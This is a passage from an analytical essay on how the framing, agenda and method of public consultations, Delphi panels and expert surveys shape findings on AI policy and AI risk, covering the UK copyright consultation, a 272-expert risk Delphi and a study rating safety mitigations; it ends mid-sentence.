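Anchoring affects what people think, but whoever sets an agenda can change a group's decision without changing anybody's mind. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, began with a vote by a flying club they belonged to on the size and make-up of its fleet. They helped to set the agenda and got the fleet they wanted. Because one meeting could be a coincidence, they also ran voting experiments with the same kind of agenda, in which members choose between sets of options until one option remains. They concluded from the results that the club's decision could not be dismissed as accidental.

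In an invented example of the mechanism, a club of 100 members must choose fleet A, B or C. Forty members rank them A, C, B, another 35 rank them B, A, C, and the other 25 rank them C, B, A. At each vote, members support the side that contains the fleet they like best.

| First vote | Result | Second vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, or one of B and C? | B and C, 60 to 40 | B or C? | C, 65 to 35 |
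| B, or one of A and C? | A and C, 65 to 35 | A or C? | A, 75 to 25 |
| C, or one of A and B? | A and B, 75 to 25 | A or B? | B, 60 to 40 |

Each fleet wins under one of the three agendas, and all three look fair. The chair needs only a rough idea of what the members want. The example assumes that members don't look ahead, though some would. Plott and Levine allowed for such differences by assuming that each member follows one of several decision rules with some probability. They limited their claim to "a range of circumstances" whose boundaries they did not know.

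In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy ran a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a series of proposals and some chairs could choose the order. Those chairs chose an order that favoured themselves. The other members punished them only weakly, because the chairs repaid support more often than ordinary members did.

Few consultations hold votes in sequence, but many narrow the options in stages, and an option dropped early is missing from the later questionnaires.

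### Percentages and odds

Even the format of an answer can greatly affect the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the results of a 2022 tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance of human extinction. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

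In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of low-probability events and then asked them to answer in odds. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. A campaigner could quote the 5% figure and an AI company the 1 in 15 million figure.

The researchers changed two things at once, so the drop doesn't show the effect of odds alone. The examples were probably anchors too, and may have caused much of the drop. Many people who wrote 1% or 2% may also have meant "almost certainly not" without ever having thought about fractions of a percent. The experiment shows that most respondents had no settled number in mind before they were asked, but not which median, if either, is nearer the truth.

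### What a presenter controls

A consultation's organisers also write the list of options. In the UK, the most popular alternative that respondents suggested was a copyright exception limited to purposes such as scientific research, which the government had not listed. In March 2026 the government promised to gather evidence on it. Respondents could suggest it only because the form had open questions, and nobody knows how many people would have chosen it had it been listed.

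The baseline is what happens if people reject the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses votes in which an official proposes a level of spending and voters can only accept it or fall back on a fixed amount. A baseline far below what voters want lets the official win with a proposal far above it. Suppose the typical voter wants to spend 100 and prefers whichever choice is closer to that. If the baseline is 40, the official can win with a proposal of 159. If it is 90, any proposal over 110 loses.

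The law usually fixes what happens if a proposal is rejected in such votes, but a government can still choose how to describe that outcome. British ministers wrote that the current position effectively prevented the creative industries from exercising their rights. Many respondents from those industries disagreed. They pointed to licences that image libraries and publishers had already sold, and said that enforcing the law better mattered more than replacing it.

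How the options are defined matters as much as which options are listed. The government did not define its broad exception, option 2, in detail. It cited the United States, Japan and Singapore as examples, but several respondents objected that the exceptions in some of these countries are not broad. Option 3 was defined more clearly, but its effect depended on how easily creators could opt out. Many creators and several AI developers rejected it with different policies in mind. The creators expected opting out to be impractical, which would make option 3 much the same as option 2. The developers feared that opting out would be so easy that the exception would have little effect.

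Many people who chose option 1 wanted copyright law left as it was, which was option 0, plus a duty on developers to disclose what they train on. Over 90% of respondents to a separate question agreed that developers should disclose their sources. If the government had listed "current law plus disclosure" as an option, it might have taken most of the votes for options 0 and 1. The replies mostly asked for better enforcement of existing rights, so "88% want stronger copyright" is a poor summary of them.

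The organisers also decide how to summarise the replies. In December 2025 the UK government counted only the preferences of online respondents and wrote that the emails generally reflected the same sentiments. When officials added the emails, support for option 1 fell seven percentage points and support for option 0, leaving the law alone, rose three. If both sets of percentages are shares of all replies, about three in ten emails backed option 1 and about as many backed option 0. Email writers opposed option 3 as firmly as online respondents did, but were much less inclined to choose option 1 over option 0.

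### Why the preference failed to persuade

Despite this effort, only 3% of replies supported the preferred option. Some of the reasons are specific to the subject. Respondents were mostly people whose income was at stake, and they knew what they wanted before they opened the form. According to CMS's *Copyright and AI*, this was also the third consultation on AI and intellectual property in five years. After the second, the previous government initially decided on a broad exception with no opt-out, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya recalled in *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). Creators therefore already had reason to work out their objections to a more drastic version of the same idea.

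Creators also had organisations to speak for them. The British Copyright Council, whose members represent over 500,000 creators and performers, called option 3 "ineffective, unworkable and damaging" in its response. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the rejection of option 3 to a well-coordinated campaign. Templates gave people with little time a ready-made alternative to the government's preferred answer. By stating a preference, the government may even have made option 3 easier to campaign against. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), the government later acknowledged that stating a preference had been a mistake.

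The kind of question may also have helped. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found that anchors strongly affected doctors' estimates of risk but did not change their choices of treatment. The UK form mainly asked people to choose, and a person can be unsure how large an effect is but still know which side to take.

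The framing may still have affected the replies. Nobody filled in a version of the form without the stated preference, so support for the preferred option, which was 3%, might have been 1% or 6% without it. The replies show only that the framing was too weak to overcome respondents' settled interests.

In many consultations on AI safety, the presenter's framing meets less resistance. A hypothetical draft rule might give developers 30 days to report a serious incident. Few respondents would ever have reported one, hardly anyone's income would depend on the number, and no association would have a template response ready. Comments would probably ask for 20 days or 45, and the officials might conclude that 30 is about right. If they had proposed 3 days, they might have concluded the same about 3. The wording of the 2025 survey on thresholds may have steered its respondents in a similar way.

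### Remedies

Giving people a reason to try harder does not seem to help. Brewer and colleagues made some of the doctors in their study accountable for their answers, and the anchors affected them as much as the others. Experimenters have also offered money for accurate answers without eliminating the effect.

It is better to collect some answers before anyone has seen the proposal, as Jacowitz and Kahneman did with their calibration group. For the reporting deadline, officials could ask a random part of their list how many days a developer should have, and send the draft to the others. The unprompted answers will vary more, and some will be silly because those respondents had no help. But if they differ greatly from the prompted answers, the prompted answers mostly reflect the draft.

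Organisers can also give people different wordings at random. AI Impacts, a research project, did this when it surveyed AI researchers about extinction, as its *FAQ* explains. One variant of the question added a limit of a hundred years. The answers held steady across the wordings in 2023, with a median of 5% or 10% for every variant. But no variant tested the change that mattered most with the public, which was asking for answers in odds after showing examples of rare events.

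Splitting the wording between two groups requires many respondents. With 10,110 online replies, the UK government could have left its preference off half the forms and measured the difference to within about two percentage points. With the 51 experts in the 2023 survey, the margin would have been nearly 30 points, so only a very large effect would have shown. Split wordings also suit invited panels better than open consultations, because newspapers would have reported the government's preference within a day, and respondents whose forms omitted it could have learned it anyway.

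For open consultations, publishing rival drafts is more practical, though the evidence for it is indirect. In a 1984 experiment, George Quattrone and colleagues randomly gave people an essay for or against SALT II, an arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the essays shifted their opinions in opposite directions. Someone who reads only the government's draft is in much the same position as someone who received only one of the essays. If a critic of the proposal writes a second draft in equal detail, respondents have two starting points, and officials can vary which one comes first. In the UK, campaigners supplied the rival text at their own expense. A small safety charity may not be able to afford a lawyer to write one, so the authority would have to pay for the rival draft.

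## Workshops and Delphi panels: 272 experts on AI risk

After settling the wording of their questions, organisers must decide whether respondents should hear one another. Organisers hold workshops mainly so that they can. An engineer can correct a lawyer's misunderstanding of how a company tests its models, and the lawyer can explain what a regulator may legally demand.

### What a workshop can miss

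Rank often keeps people from speaking freely. A junior inspector may keep quiet after her director has spoken. People are also reluctant to abandon a position they have defended in front of colleagues. Speaking order matters too. If the first two speakers praise outside audits, the third may decide that the question is settled, and later speakers will mostly respond to the first two.

Information that only one person has is the hardest to bring out, because nobody else knows enough to ask about it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied this problem with 228 students, who met in groups of four to choose one of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good facts, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so A was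 the best choice for anyone who saw all the facts.

In some groups all four members read the full profiles. In the others the researchers split up the facts, so that each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two each. Together the members still had every fact, and the researchers had told them that their colleagues might know things they didn't.

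| What the members read | Favoured A before discussion | Favoured A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profiles | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Split facts that made B look best to everyone | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Split facts that made B look best to half the group and C to the other half | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Only 7 of the 38 groups with split facts (18%) chose A. If those groups had pooled what they knew, support for A would have risen sharply during the discussion, but it fell slightly. Stasser and Titus had expected an early disagreement between B and C to draw out the missing facts, but it didn't. All seven groups that chose A happened to include at least two members who had favoured A from the start. After the discussion, members of the groups with split facts remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand.

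A workshop on an audit rule could go the same way. Suppose everyone in the room has read about the benefits of audits, and one engineer also knows that her team changes its models until two days before release. The group will probably talk mostly about the benefits. Even if she speaks up, the others may not change their minds. In later experiments, people tended to stick to their first preference even after the group had discussed all the information.

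Students choosing between fictional candidates have little at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. The kind of question may also matter. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested the idea that groups overlook less information when they believe their problem has a provably correct answer. Groups of students worked on a murder mystery, some believing that they had enough evidence to solve it and others that they did not. A group judging an untried AI rule is more like the groups that believed they lacked enough evidence.

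### How a Delphi panel works

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to obtain a reliable expert consensus. Khodyakov (2023) notes that people often use such a consensus in place of missing empirical evidence.

In the first round, panellists fill in a questionnaire alone and, in most modern versions, give their reasons. The organisers then summarise the answers, for example as a median and a chart of how many people gave each rating, and remove the names from the written reasons. In the second round, panellists see the summary and the reasons, and may keep or change their answers. The organisers can repeat the cycle for as long as panellists are willing to continue, then report the last round as the group's judgement.

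Rank and loss of face matter less in a Delphi panel because participants don't know whose opinion they are contradicting or who has changed their mind. Everyone answers the first round at the same time, so nobody speaks first. An engineer who knows an awkward fact can write it down for the others to see, even if she would never have interrupted a meeting to say it.

But she has to think of writing it, and the others have to read it. They can't ask her a question on the spot, and in a large panel her comment may be one of hundreds. They then depend largely on the organisers' summary, as people in a meeting depend on the chair, so a poor summary can hide a fact as thoroughly as a talkative director can.

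### The 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run from September to November 2025. The core team came from MIT and the University of Queensland, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of these, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

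The researchers invited 826 people by emailing contacts in their own database and asking participants to nominate colleagues. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form, and the researchers could not track how many people saw those invitations. Because four in five of the 826 did not complete the survey, the possible results for that whole group span a very wide range. Only 9 of the 227 experts who named their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company, whereas nearly half of the respondents to the 2023 survey worked at AI labs.

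Panellists judged 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm between late 2025 and late 2030. An expert might put 10 points on negligible harm, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. This expert would be giving a 15% probability of catastrophic harm and an average severity of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy.

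They did this twice. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address them. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
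|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, that number fell to five, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), and every risk stayed above 5%. The severity ranking of the top five risks means little because their averages were all between 3.44 and 3.49.

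Each figure in the table comes from a subset of the 272 experts. Panellists rated only the risks on which they said they had expertise, except in a question about their top three concerns. About 120 people rated dangerous capabilities and 34 rated environmental harm. The researchers point out that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in, and that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. They chose specialists over forecasters with track records because they thought generalists would lack the knowledge to compare 24 technical risks.

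Other panels have produced much lower figures. One, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, though the definitions may differ. Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a standard that would also count 20% and 2% as consistent.

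### What counted as consensus

Panellists also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of organisation or person are to each risk and how responsible each kind is for addressing it. The study's main text defines consensus on these ratings as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% on the median itself. The supplement gives the second threshold as more than 50%, so an item with 55% of its answers on the median would meet the supplement's threshold but not the main text's.

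Panellists rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as most vulnerable, and governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI as most responsible. They reached consensus on most ratings of users' vulnerability and on developers' responsibility for most risks. Consensus was much rarer in the middle of the scale. Panellists reached it on 81% of items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

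The scale probably explains some of that difference. If the median is 5, at least half the panel must have answered 5, which nearly satisfies the second part of the rule. A median of 3 is possible even if few people answered 3. The first part is harder to satisfy with a median of 5, because only 4 and 5 are within a point of it, while 2, 3 and 4 are within a point of 3.

Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to the probabilities of catastrophe because they considered consensus thresholds unsuitable for probability distributions. They report that the experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The 21.5% is therefore an average of widely different opinions, and it would be wrong to report it as a figure that experts agree on.

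Even the definition of catastrophe was open to interpretation. One expert may have had a million deaths in mind and another a $100 billion loss, a far less severe outcome. A $50 billion loss fit no severity level, because the researchers had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion during testing without changing the level below it.

### A mitigation that nobody described

Two admissions in the paper rule out reading the fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities as an estimate of what safety policy can achieve.

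The first limitation Saeri and colleagues acknowledge is that they left the mitigation scenario undefined. Panellists read one sentence about "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" and had to imagine the rest. The researchers kept it short on purpose, because a figure such as a share of GDP might have anchored the answers, but they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. If one expert pictures compulsory licences and audits and answers 4%, while another pictures voluntary guidelines and answers 20%, the average is 12%, which neither expert gave as an estimate for either policy.

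A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that some event happens or some policy is in place. The panel's 12% is a conditional forecast that doesn't specify a policy, so no ministry can read the 9.5-point fall as the benefit of any particular action. The wording also required anyone who took it literally to lower their estimate at least a little, because an effort that reduced no risk could hardly be cost-effective. Average severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points.

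The probability of catastrophe fell most for the risks where it had been highest. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations: experts may think that these risks are easier to reduce, measures against them may already be under way, or a high probability has more room to fall. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also acknowledge that they did not ask the panel which mitigations work, which measures anyone should adopt, or how hard each risk would be to reduce. They list these omissions among the study's limitations and suggest a separate Delphi on the effectiveness of mitigations.

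In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, the researchers write that "experts point to three implications": stronger controls, rules with enforcement, and international coordination on some risks. All three may be sensible, and some panellists argued for regulation in their written comments. But the ratings cover danger, vulnerability and responsibility, not whether these measures would work. A panellist could hold governments responsible for a risk and still doubt that any law they are likely to pass would reduce it.

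The written comments did reveal problems that the ratings would have hidden. Responding to two colleagues' remarks on AI that performs worse for some groups of people, one panellist asked whether "harm" meant total harm or harm compared with doing the same task without AI. Another risk concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale had no category for harm to an AI. The comments showed that experts had interpreted the question differently, so the researchers left that risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean that it is unimportant.

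### Does the method make experts more accurate?

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) gives the best-known tally of experiments that compared Delphi groups with other ways of combining opinions.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups, whose members' separate answers are simply combined | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
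| Ordinary groups that meet and talk | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi were no better than averaging, each of the 14 decisive studies in the first row would be equally likely to go either way, and Delphi would win 12 or more about once in 155 attempts. The second row is weaker evidence, since Delphi would win five or more of six by chance about once in nine attempts. Counting wins also ignores the size of the improvements, and experiments that found no difference may not have been published. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures, so the gain may come from having some structure rather than from Delphi's in particular.

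They also warn that laboratory Delphi panels differ from the original idea, for example in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they receive. They think this could make Delphi look worse than it is, and that a panel run to the ideal specification might outperform the laboratory ones. Still, experimenters can score a panel only on questions whose answers are known or soon will be. Nobody can properly score a single panel's 21.5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, even in 2030, because whether the catastrophe happened would not show if 21.5% was accurate.

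Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a RAND report for the US Air Force, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman wanted researchers to use rigorous questionnaires and experiments instead, and to keep Delphi at most as an informal way of generating ideas.

Two replies appeared the next year. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were badly run but objected to judging the method by its poor applications. Joseph Coates defended it as a last resort for problems too complex for better tools, and thought its main value was in making participants question their assumptions. Goldschmidt's reply fits the later evidence fairly well, since Delphi beat simple averaging in most of the experiments that Rowe and Wright counted. Coates's defence concedes more, because if the benefit is what participants learn, the final numbers have no special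 authority and an official who took no part gains little from them.

### Agreement without accuracy

Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in RAND's own experiments, a wide spread of answers in the first round generally shrank with each later round. Such convergence can happen while the group's answer stays the same, so it does not by itself show that the panel is getting closer to the truth, as readers tend to assume.

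In an invented example, organisers ask a panel of five what share of serious AI incidents companies would report under a new rule, and the true figure later turns out to be 20%. After each round, every panellist moves their estimate halfway towards the group's median.

| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 20% | 35% | 42.5% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 45% | 47.5% |
| Academic | 50% | 50% | 50% |
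| Engineer | 60% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Company director | 80% | 65% | 57.5% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 60 points | 30 points | 15 points |
| Error of the average | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |

By the third round the panel looks nearly unanimous, but its average is as wrong as it was at the beginning. The inspector was right in the first round, but she deferred to the others, so the results no longer include her correct answer.

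A simple identity separates the two things that the rounds can change. If T is the true value, then:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the answers

In round 1 this gives 900 + 400 = 1,300, and in round 3 it gives 900 + 25 = 925. The typical panellist has improved because those with extreme answers moved towards the middle, but an official who uses the group's average gains nothing, because the first term is still 900.

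Suppose instead that the inspector explains in round 1 that companies reported only a fifth of incidents under a similar rule in another industry, and the other four each move halfway towards her answer. The second-round answers are then 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 50%. The gap between highest and lowest is 30 points and the variance is 100, as in round 2 of the table, but the average is now 35% and its error has halved to 15 points. Because the spread is the same in both cases, a reader can't use it to tell which one occurred.

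To judge why panellists changed their answers, a reader needs the first-round answers and the reasons people gave for changing them. Movement after one panellist supplies a fact that others can check is a good sign, and a much stronger one than movement after everyone has seen a bar chart of the group's results. The first-round answers are also the last ones that panellists gave without seeing those results, so later agreement adds fewer independent opinions than it seems to.

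Saeri and colleagues have published their data, but the main text of their paper gives no figures for how ratings moved between rounds. In rounds 2 and 3, the form already contained each panellist's previous answers to save effort, which also made changing nothing the easiest response. A panellist whose rating stayed the same might have considered other people's arguments and kept their view, or might have just clicked through the page.

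### A panel designed to disagree

In 1970 the computer scientist Murray Turoff proposed a variant called the policy Delphi, for questions that have no single correct answer. It sets out the range of opinions and the assumptions behind them, without aiming for consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* used this version with its 29 European experts.

The researchers invited 203 people. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, which asked about more concrete policies. Only 12 answered both, because the researchers let newcomers join to widen the range of views. They described the first-round results only in general terms and did not ask anyone to revise an answer. This avoids pressure to conform, but it also means the study can't show whether any argument changed anybody's mind.

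Most usefully, the study asked respondents to rate many of the same statements for both probability and desirability. For example, 86% said it was desirable for robust instruments of global AI governance to exist by the end of the decade, while 28% thought it likely. In response to another statement, 81% thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, and nobody called that desirable. A survey that only asked whether people "support" global governance would have found strong support but missed the doubt that it would be in place by the end of the decade.

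The researchers call this the gap between desirability and probability. It is a fairly crude indicator of feasibility, since a proposal may seem unlikely because it is technically hard or because governments could adopt it but won't. The written comments help explain the ratings. Several panellists favoured citizen participation but wanted it limited to where it would work, so that it didn't become a token gesture. Citizen participation came last when the researchers asked the panel to rank priorities.

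The panel's consensus rule was also much looser than that of the 272-expert study. "High consensus" required at least 80% of answers to fall in two neighbouring categories. On whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% "neutral", which counted as high consensus. The panel rated enforcement resources highest among the factors that could keep the EU's rules up to date, with 67% answering "very important" and 17% choosing the next category. That result also counted, but it would have failed the 90% test that Saeri and colleagues used.

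Some of the agreement probably comes from who took part. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry to regulate itself, but only one of the 19 respondents came from industry. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points.

The researchers had expected more disagreement than the ratings showed, and they found more of it in the written answers. Panellists gave similar scores for the size of AI's risks, but some were thinking of harms to society in the coming years and others of the long-term danger of losing control of advanced systems. Two people who both rate the risk as 4 out of 5 may therefore want entirely different laws.

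## Feasible and effective: 76 experts rate 27 safety measures

Unlike the later study by Saeri and colleagues, which left its panel to imagine the mitigations, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) by Uuk and colleagues named specific measures and asked 76 experts which ones would work. The measures apply to general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as large language models. The act places extra duties on the developers of models that pose "systemic risks", meaning harms that could spread widely through society, and the researchers wanted to help officials put those duties into practice.

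### From 37 measures to a top three

The researchers drew up a list of 37 measures from the literature. Fifteen people rated these in connection with a workshop, and the final questionnaire contained 27. The 76 experts did not rate any measure dropped before then, so nobody can say how it would have compared with the ones that stayed.

Of 303 people invited, 76 (25%) took part, so selection bias could easily have affected the results, as it did in the 2023 survey of lab practices. The participants specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and accidents. Only six (7.9%) worked in industry.

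The experts judged the measures against four risks: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, CBRN harm, and discrimination. Three measures did best. For each of the four risks, more than 60% of experts agreed that these would be effective:

- audits of a model by a third party before release
- risk assessments before release
- reporting of safety incidents, combined with sharing of security information

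The researchers also asked each expert to choose up to ten measures they would combine. Third-party audits were the most common choice, appearing in 64% of the lists, and the other two appeared in more than 40%. If every expert had picked ten of the 27 measures at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the lists, so 64% is well above chance but 40% is only slightly above it.

Machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing particular knowledge from a trained model, came last, appearing in only 9% of lists (seven people). Between 25% and 30% of the answers about it were "I don't know", so some experts may have left it out because they knew little about it. Know-your-customer screening, which checks who customers are before giving them access to a model, received the highest share of "not feasible" answers, about 9%.

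### What the 91% measured

The study's most quotable result comes from that 9%. Uuk and colleagues write that experts considered "all evaluated measures to be technically feasible", with every measure rated at least 91%. A reader would naturally take this to mean that the researchers asked the experts whether each measure was feasible and at least 91% said yes.

The researchers asked how effective each measure would be, with no separate question about feasibility. One of the seven possible answers was "not feasible", and anyone who chose another answer, including "I don't know", counted as thinking the measure feasible. The researchers also defined "not feasible" narrowly, as applying only to measures for which the science is not yet mature.

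| What a respondent might think | Likely answer | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can do it, and it would help | Agree | Feasible |
| Developers can do it, but it would not help | Disagree | Feasible |
| Nobody can do it properly, so it would not help | Disagree, or "not feasible" | Either |
| The science is ready, but no regulator has the staff | Agree or disagree | Feasible |
| I have never looked into it | "I don't know" | Feasible |

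Two answers are true for the respondent in the third row, who can choose only one. Someone who thinks unlearning cannot reliably remove dangerous knowledge might well disagree that it is effective, and would then count as supporting its feasibility.

The percentages also seem to be shares of ratings rather than of experts. Some of the "not feasible" shares are as low as 0.7%, but a single expert out of 76 would be 1.3%. The researchers most likely pooled the ratings for all four risks. If every expert rated every measure once for each risk, there were 304 ratings per measure, and 0.7% is two of them. The 9% for customer screening would then be about 27 ratings, which could have come from as few as seven experts or as many as 27. So the share of experts who considered screening infeasible against at least one of the risks could be anywhere from 9% to 36%.

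The 91% figure shows only that few experts, who were not asked directly, objected that the science behind these measures was too immature. The researchers also invited written comments on feasibility, but only 24 people made any. The figure doesn't cover money, staff or law, which also determine whether a developer can carry out a measure. Because only six of the 76 respondents came from industry, few had first-hand knowledge of what that would take.

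### What respondents had to assume

Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that developers implemented it well, and that competent regulators oversaw it. This is useful because it stops experts from each imagining a different policy, as the 272-expert panel may have done.

However, the experts were told to assume that developers carry out each measure well, so they rated efficacy rather than effectiveness, despite the study's title. Effectiveness also depends on whether firms adopt and obey a measure and whether anyone enforces it. The researchers list the assumption among their limitations, but people repeat the word "effective" rather than the caveat. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the "not feasible" answer, because supposing that developers carry out a measure well implies that they can.

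The ratings also don't measure how large the reduction would be. An expert who thinks audits would prevent 2% of CBRN harm and one who thinks they would prevent 60% can both agree that audits are effective. So 70% of experts might agree that a measure is effective whether its expected benefit is large or tiny.

### From efficacy to effectiveness

A simple model shows how far the two can drift apart:

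realised reduction = efficacy × coverage × compliance × quality of execution

Coverage is the share of the harm that comes from developers the rule applies to. Compliance is the share of that harm for which those developers do what the rule requires. Quality is the fraction of the full benefit they get when they do it. With invented values for an audit rule, the result looks like this:

| Factor | Value | Harm prevented after this step |
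|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.5 | 50% |
| Coverage | 0.7 | 35% |
| Compliance | 0.6 | 21% |
| Quality of execution | 0.5 | 10.5% |

A measure that would halve the harm under ideal conditions removes about a tenth of the harm. None of the later values is especially pessimistic. Compliance of 0.6 would be optimistic for some rules. When New York City required audits of hiring algorithms, few of the employers that researchers checked had published an audit.

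Public health researchers have used this kind of calculation for decades. Karim and de Savigny (2023), in *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, credit Peter Tugwell and colleagues with first expressing it, in 1985, as a chain of conditional probabilities. The five factors were the treatment's efficacy, its coverage, the accuracy of diagnosis, whether health workers followed the guidelines, and whether patients kept to the treatment. Studies of real health systems typically find that fewer than 20% of the people who need a treatment benefit from it, even when its efficacy is above 80%. Moderate losses at each step can produce that result. If each of the other four steps works 70% of the time, a treatment with 80% efficacy benefits 0.8 × 0.7⁴, or 19%, of the people who need it.

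The losses can reverse a ranking. Suppose a duty to report incidents has an efficacy of only 0.2, but is so simple that coverage and compliance are both 0.9 and quality is 0.8. It would prevent 13% of the harm, more than the audit rule with its efficacy of 0.5. Experts told to assume good execution would correctly rank the audits first, but an official who used their ranking to set priorities would pick the rule that prevents less harm.

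In this model, improving a measure's efficacy alone can achieve little. Even a perfect audit, with an efficacy of 1, would prevent only 21% of the harm if the other three values stayed the same. Spending on inspectors who raise compliance and quality to 0.8 each would bring the original audit to 22%. Karim and de Savigny complain that health policy tends to favour narrow technical improvements over repairs to the system that delivers them.

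### When multiplication is wrong

The formula holds only if each factor describes what remains after the previous step, weighted by harm. Compliance is easy to get wrong because the firms most willing to obey may be the ones that needed the rule least. For example, half the covered firms might be careful, cause 20% of the harm and always comply, while the careless half cause 80% and comply one time in five. Average compliance would still be 60% per firm, but only 36% when weighted by harm, and the realised reduction would drop from 10.5% to 6.3%.

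Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the factors rise and fall together. Suppose a rule protects two equal groups of people, with coverage and compliance both 0.9 for one group and both 0.3 for the other. The averages are both 0.6, which multiply to 0.36, but the true average is (0.81 + 0.09) / 2, or 0.45. Multiplying the averages therefore understates the total benefit, and the result doesn't show that one group gets nine times as much of it as the other. Similarly, according to *Does Consideration and Assessment of Effects on Health Equity Affect the Conclusions*, medical treatments may lose up to two thirds of their effectiveness among vulnerable people, because coverage, screening, health workers' compliance and patients' adherence are all lower for them.

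The formula is even less accurate for deliberate misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack needs only one capable model, so if nine providers out of ten screen their customers, the attacker can go to the tenth. The formula would still use a coverage of 0.9, but the true reduction could be close to zero until nearly every provider takes part. Multiplication works better for harms such as biased hiring decisions, where one company's failure doesn't depend on another's.

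Sometimes the product is too low. A developer that expects an audit may fix problems before the auditor arrives, and developers outside the rule may copy the practice because their customers ask for it. A factor between 0 and 1 also cannot represent harm done by the measure itself. A sloppy audit that passes a dangerous model might lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, so the factor for quality of execution would need to be negative.

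The model is still useful, mainly as a list of questions that the 76 experts never had to answer. An official who has no idea what the compliance rate will be can learn from it that the forecast depends on that rate.

### What practitioners can testify to

Implementation science, the study of how organisations put proven treatments and programmes into routine use, treats these questions separately. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) uses eight "implementation outcomes" that Proctor and others proposed in 2011. The three that matter most here are acceptability, feasibility and fidelity. The first two mean much the same as they do for AI proposals. Fidelity is how closely people carry out a measure as prescribed, which roughly covers compliance and quality in the formula above. The other five are adoption, appropriateness, cost, penetration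 (the share of eligible people reached) and sustainability.

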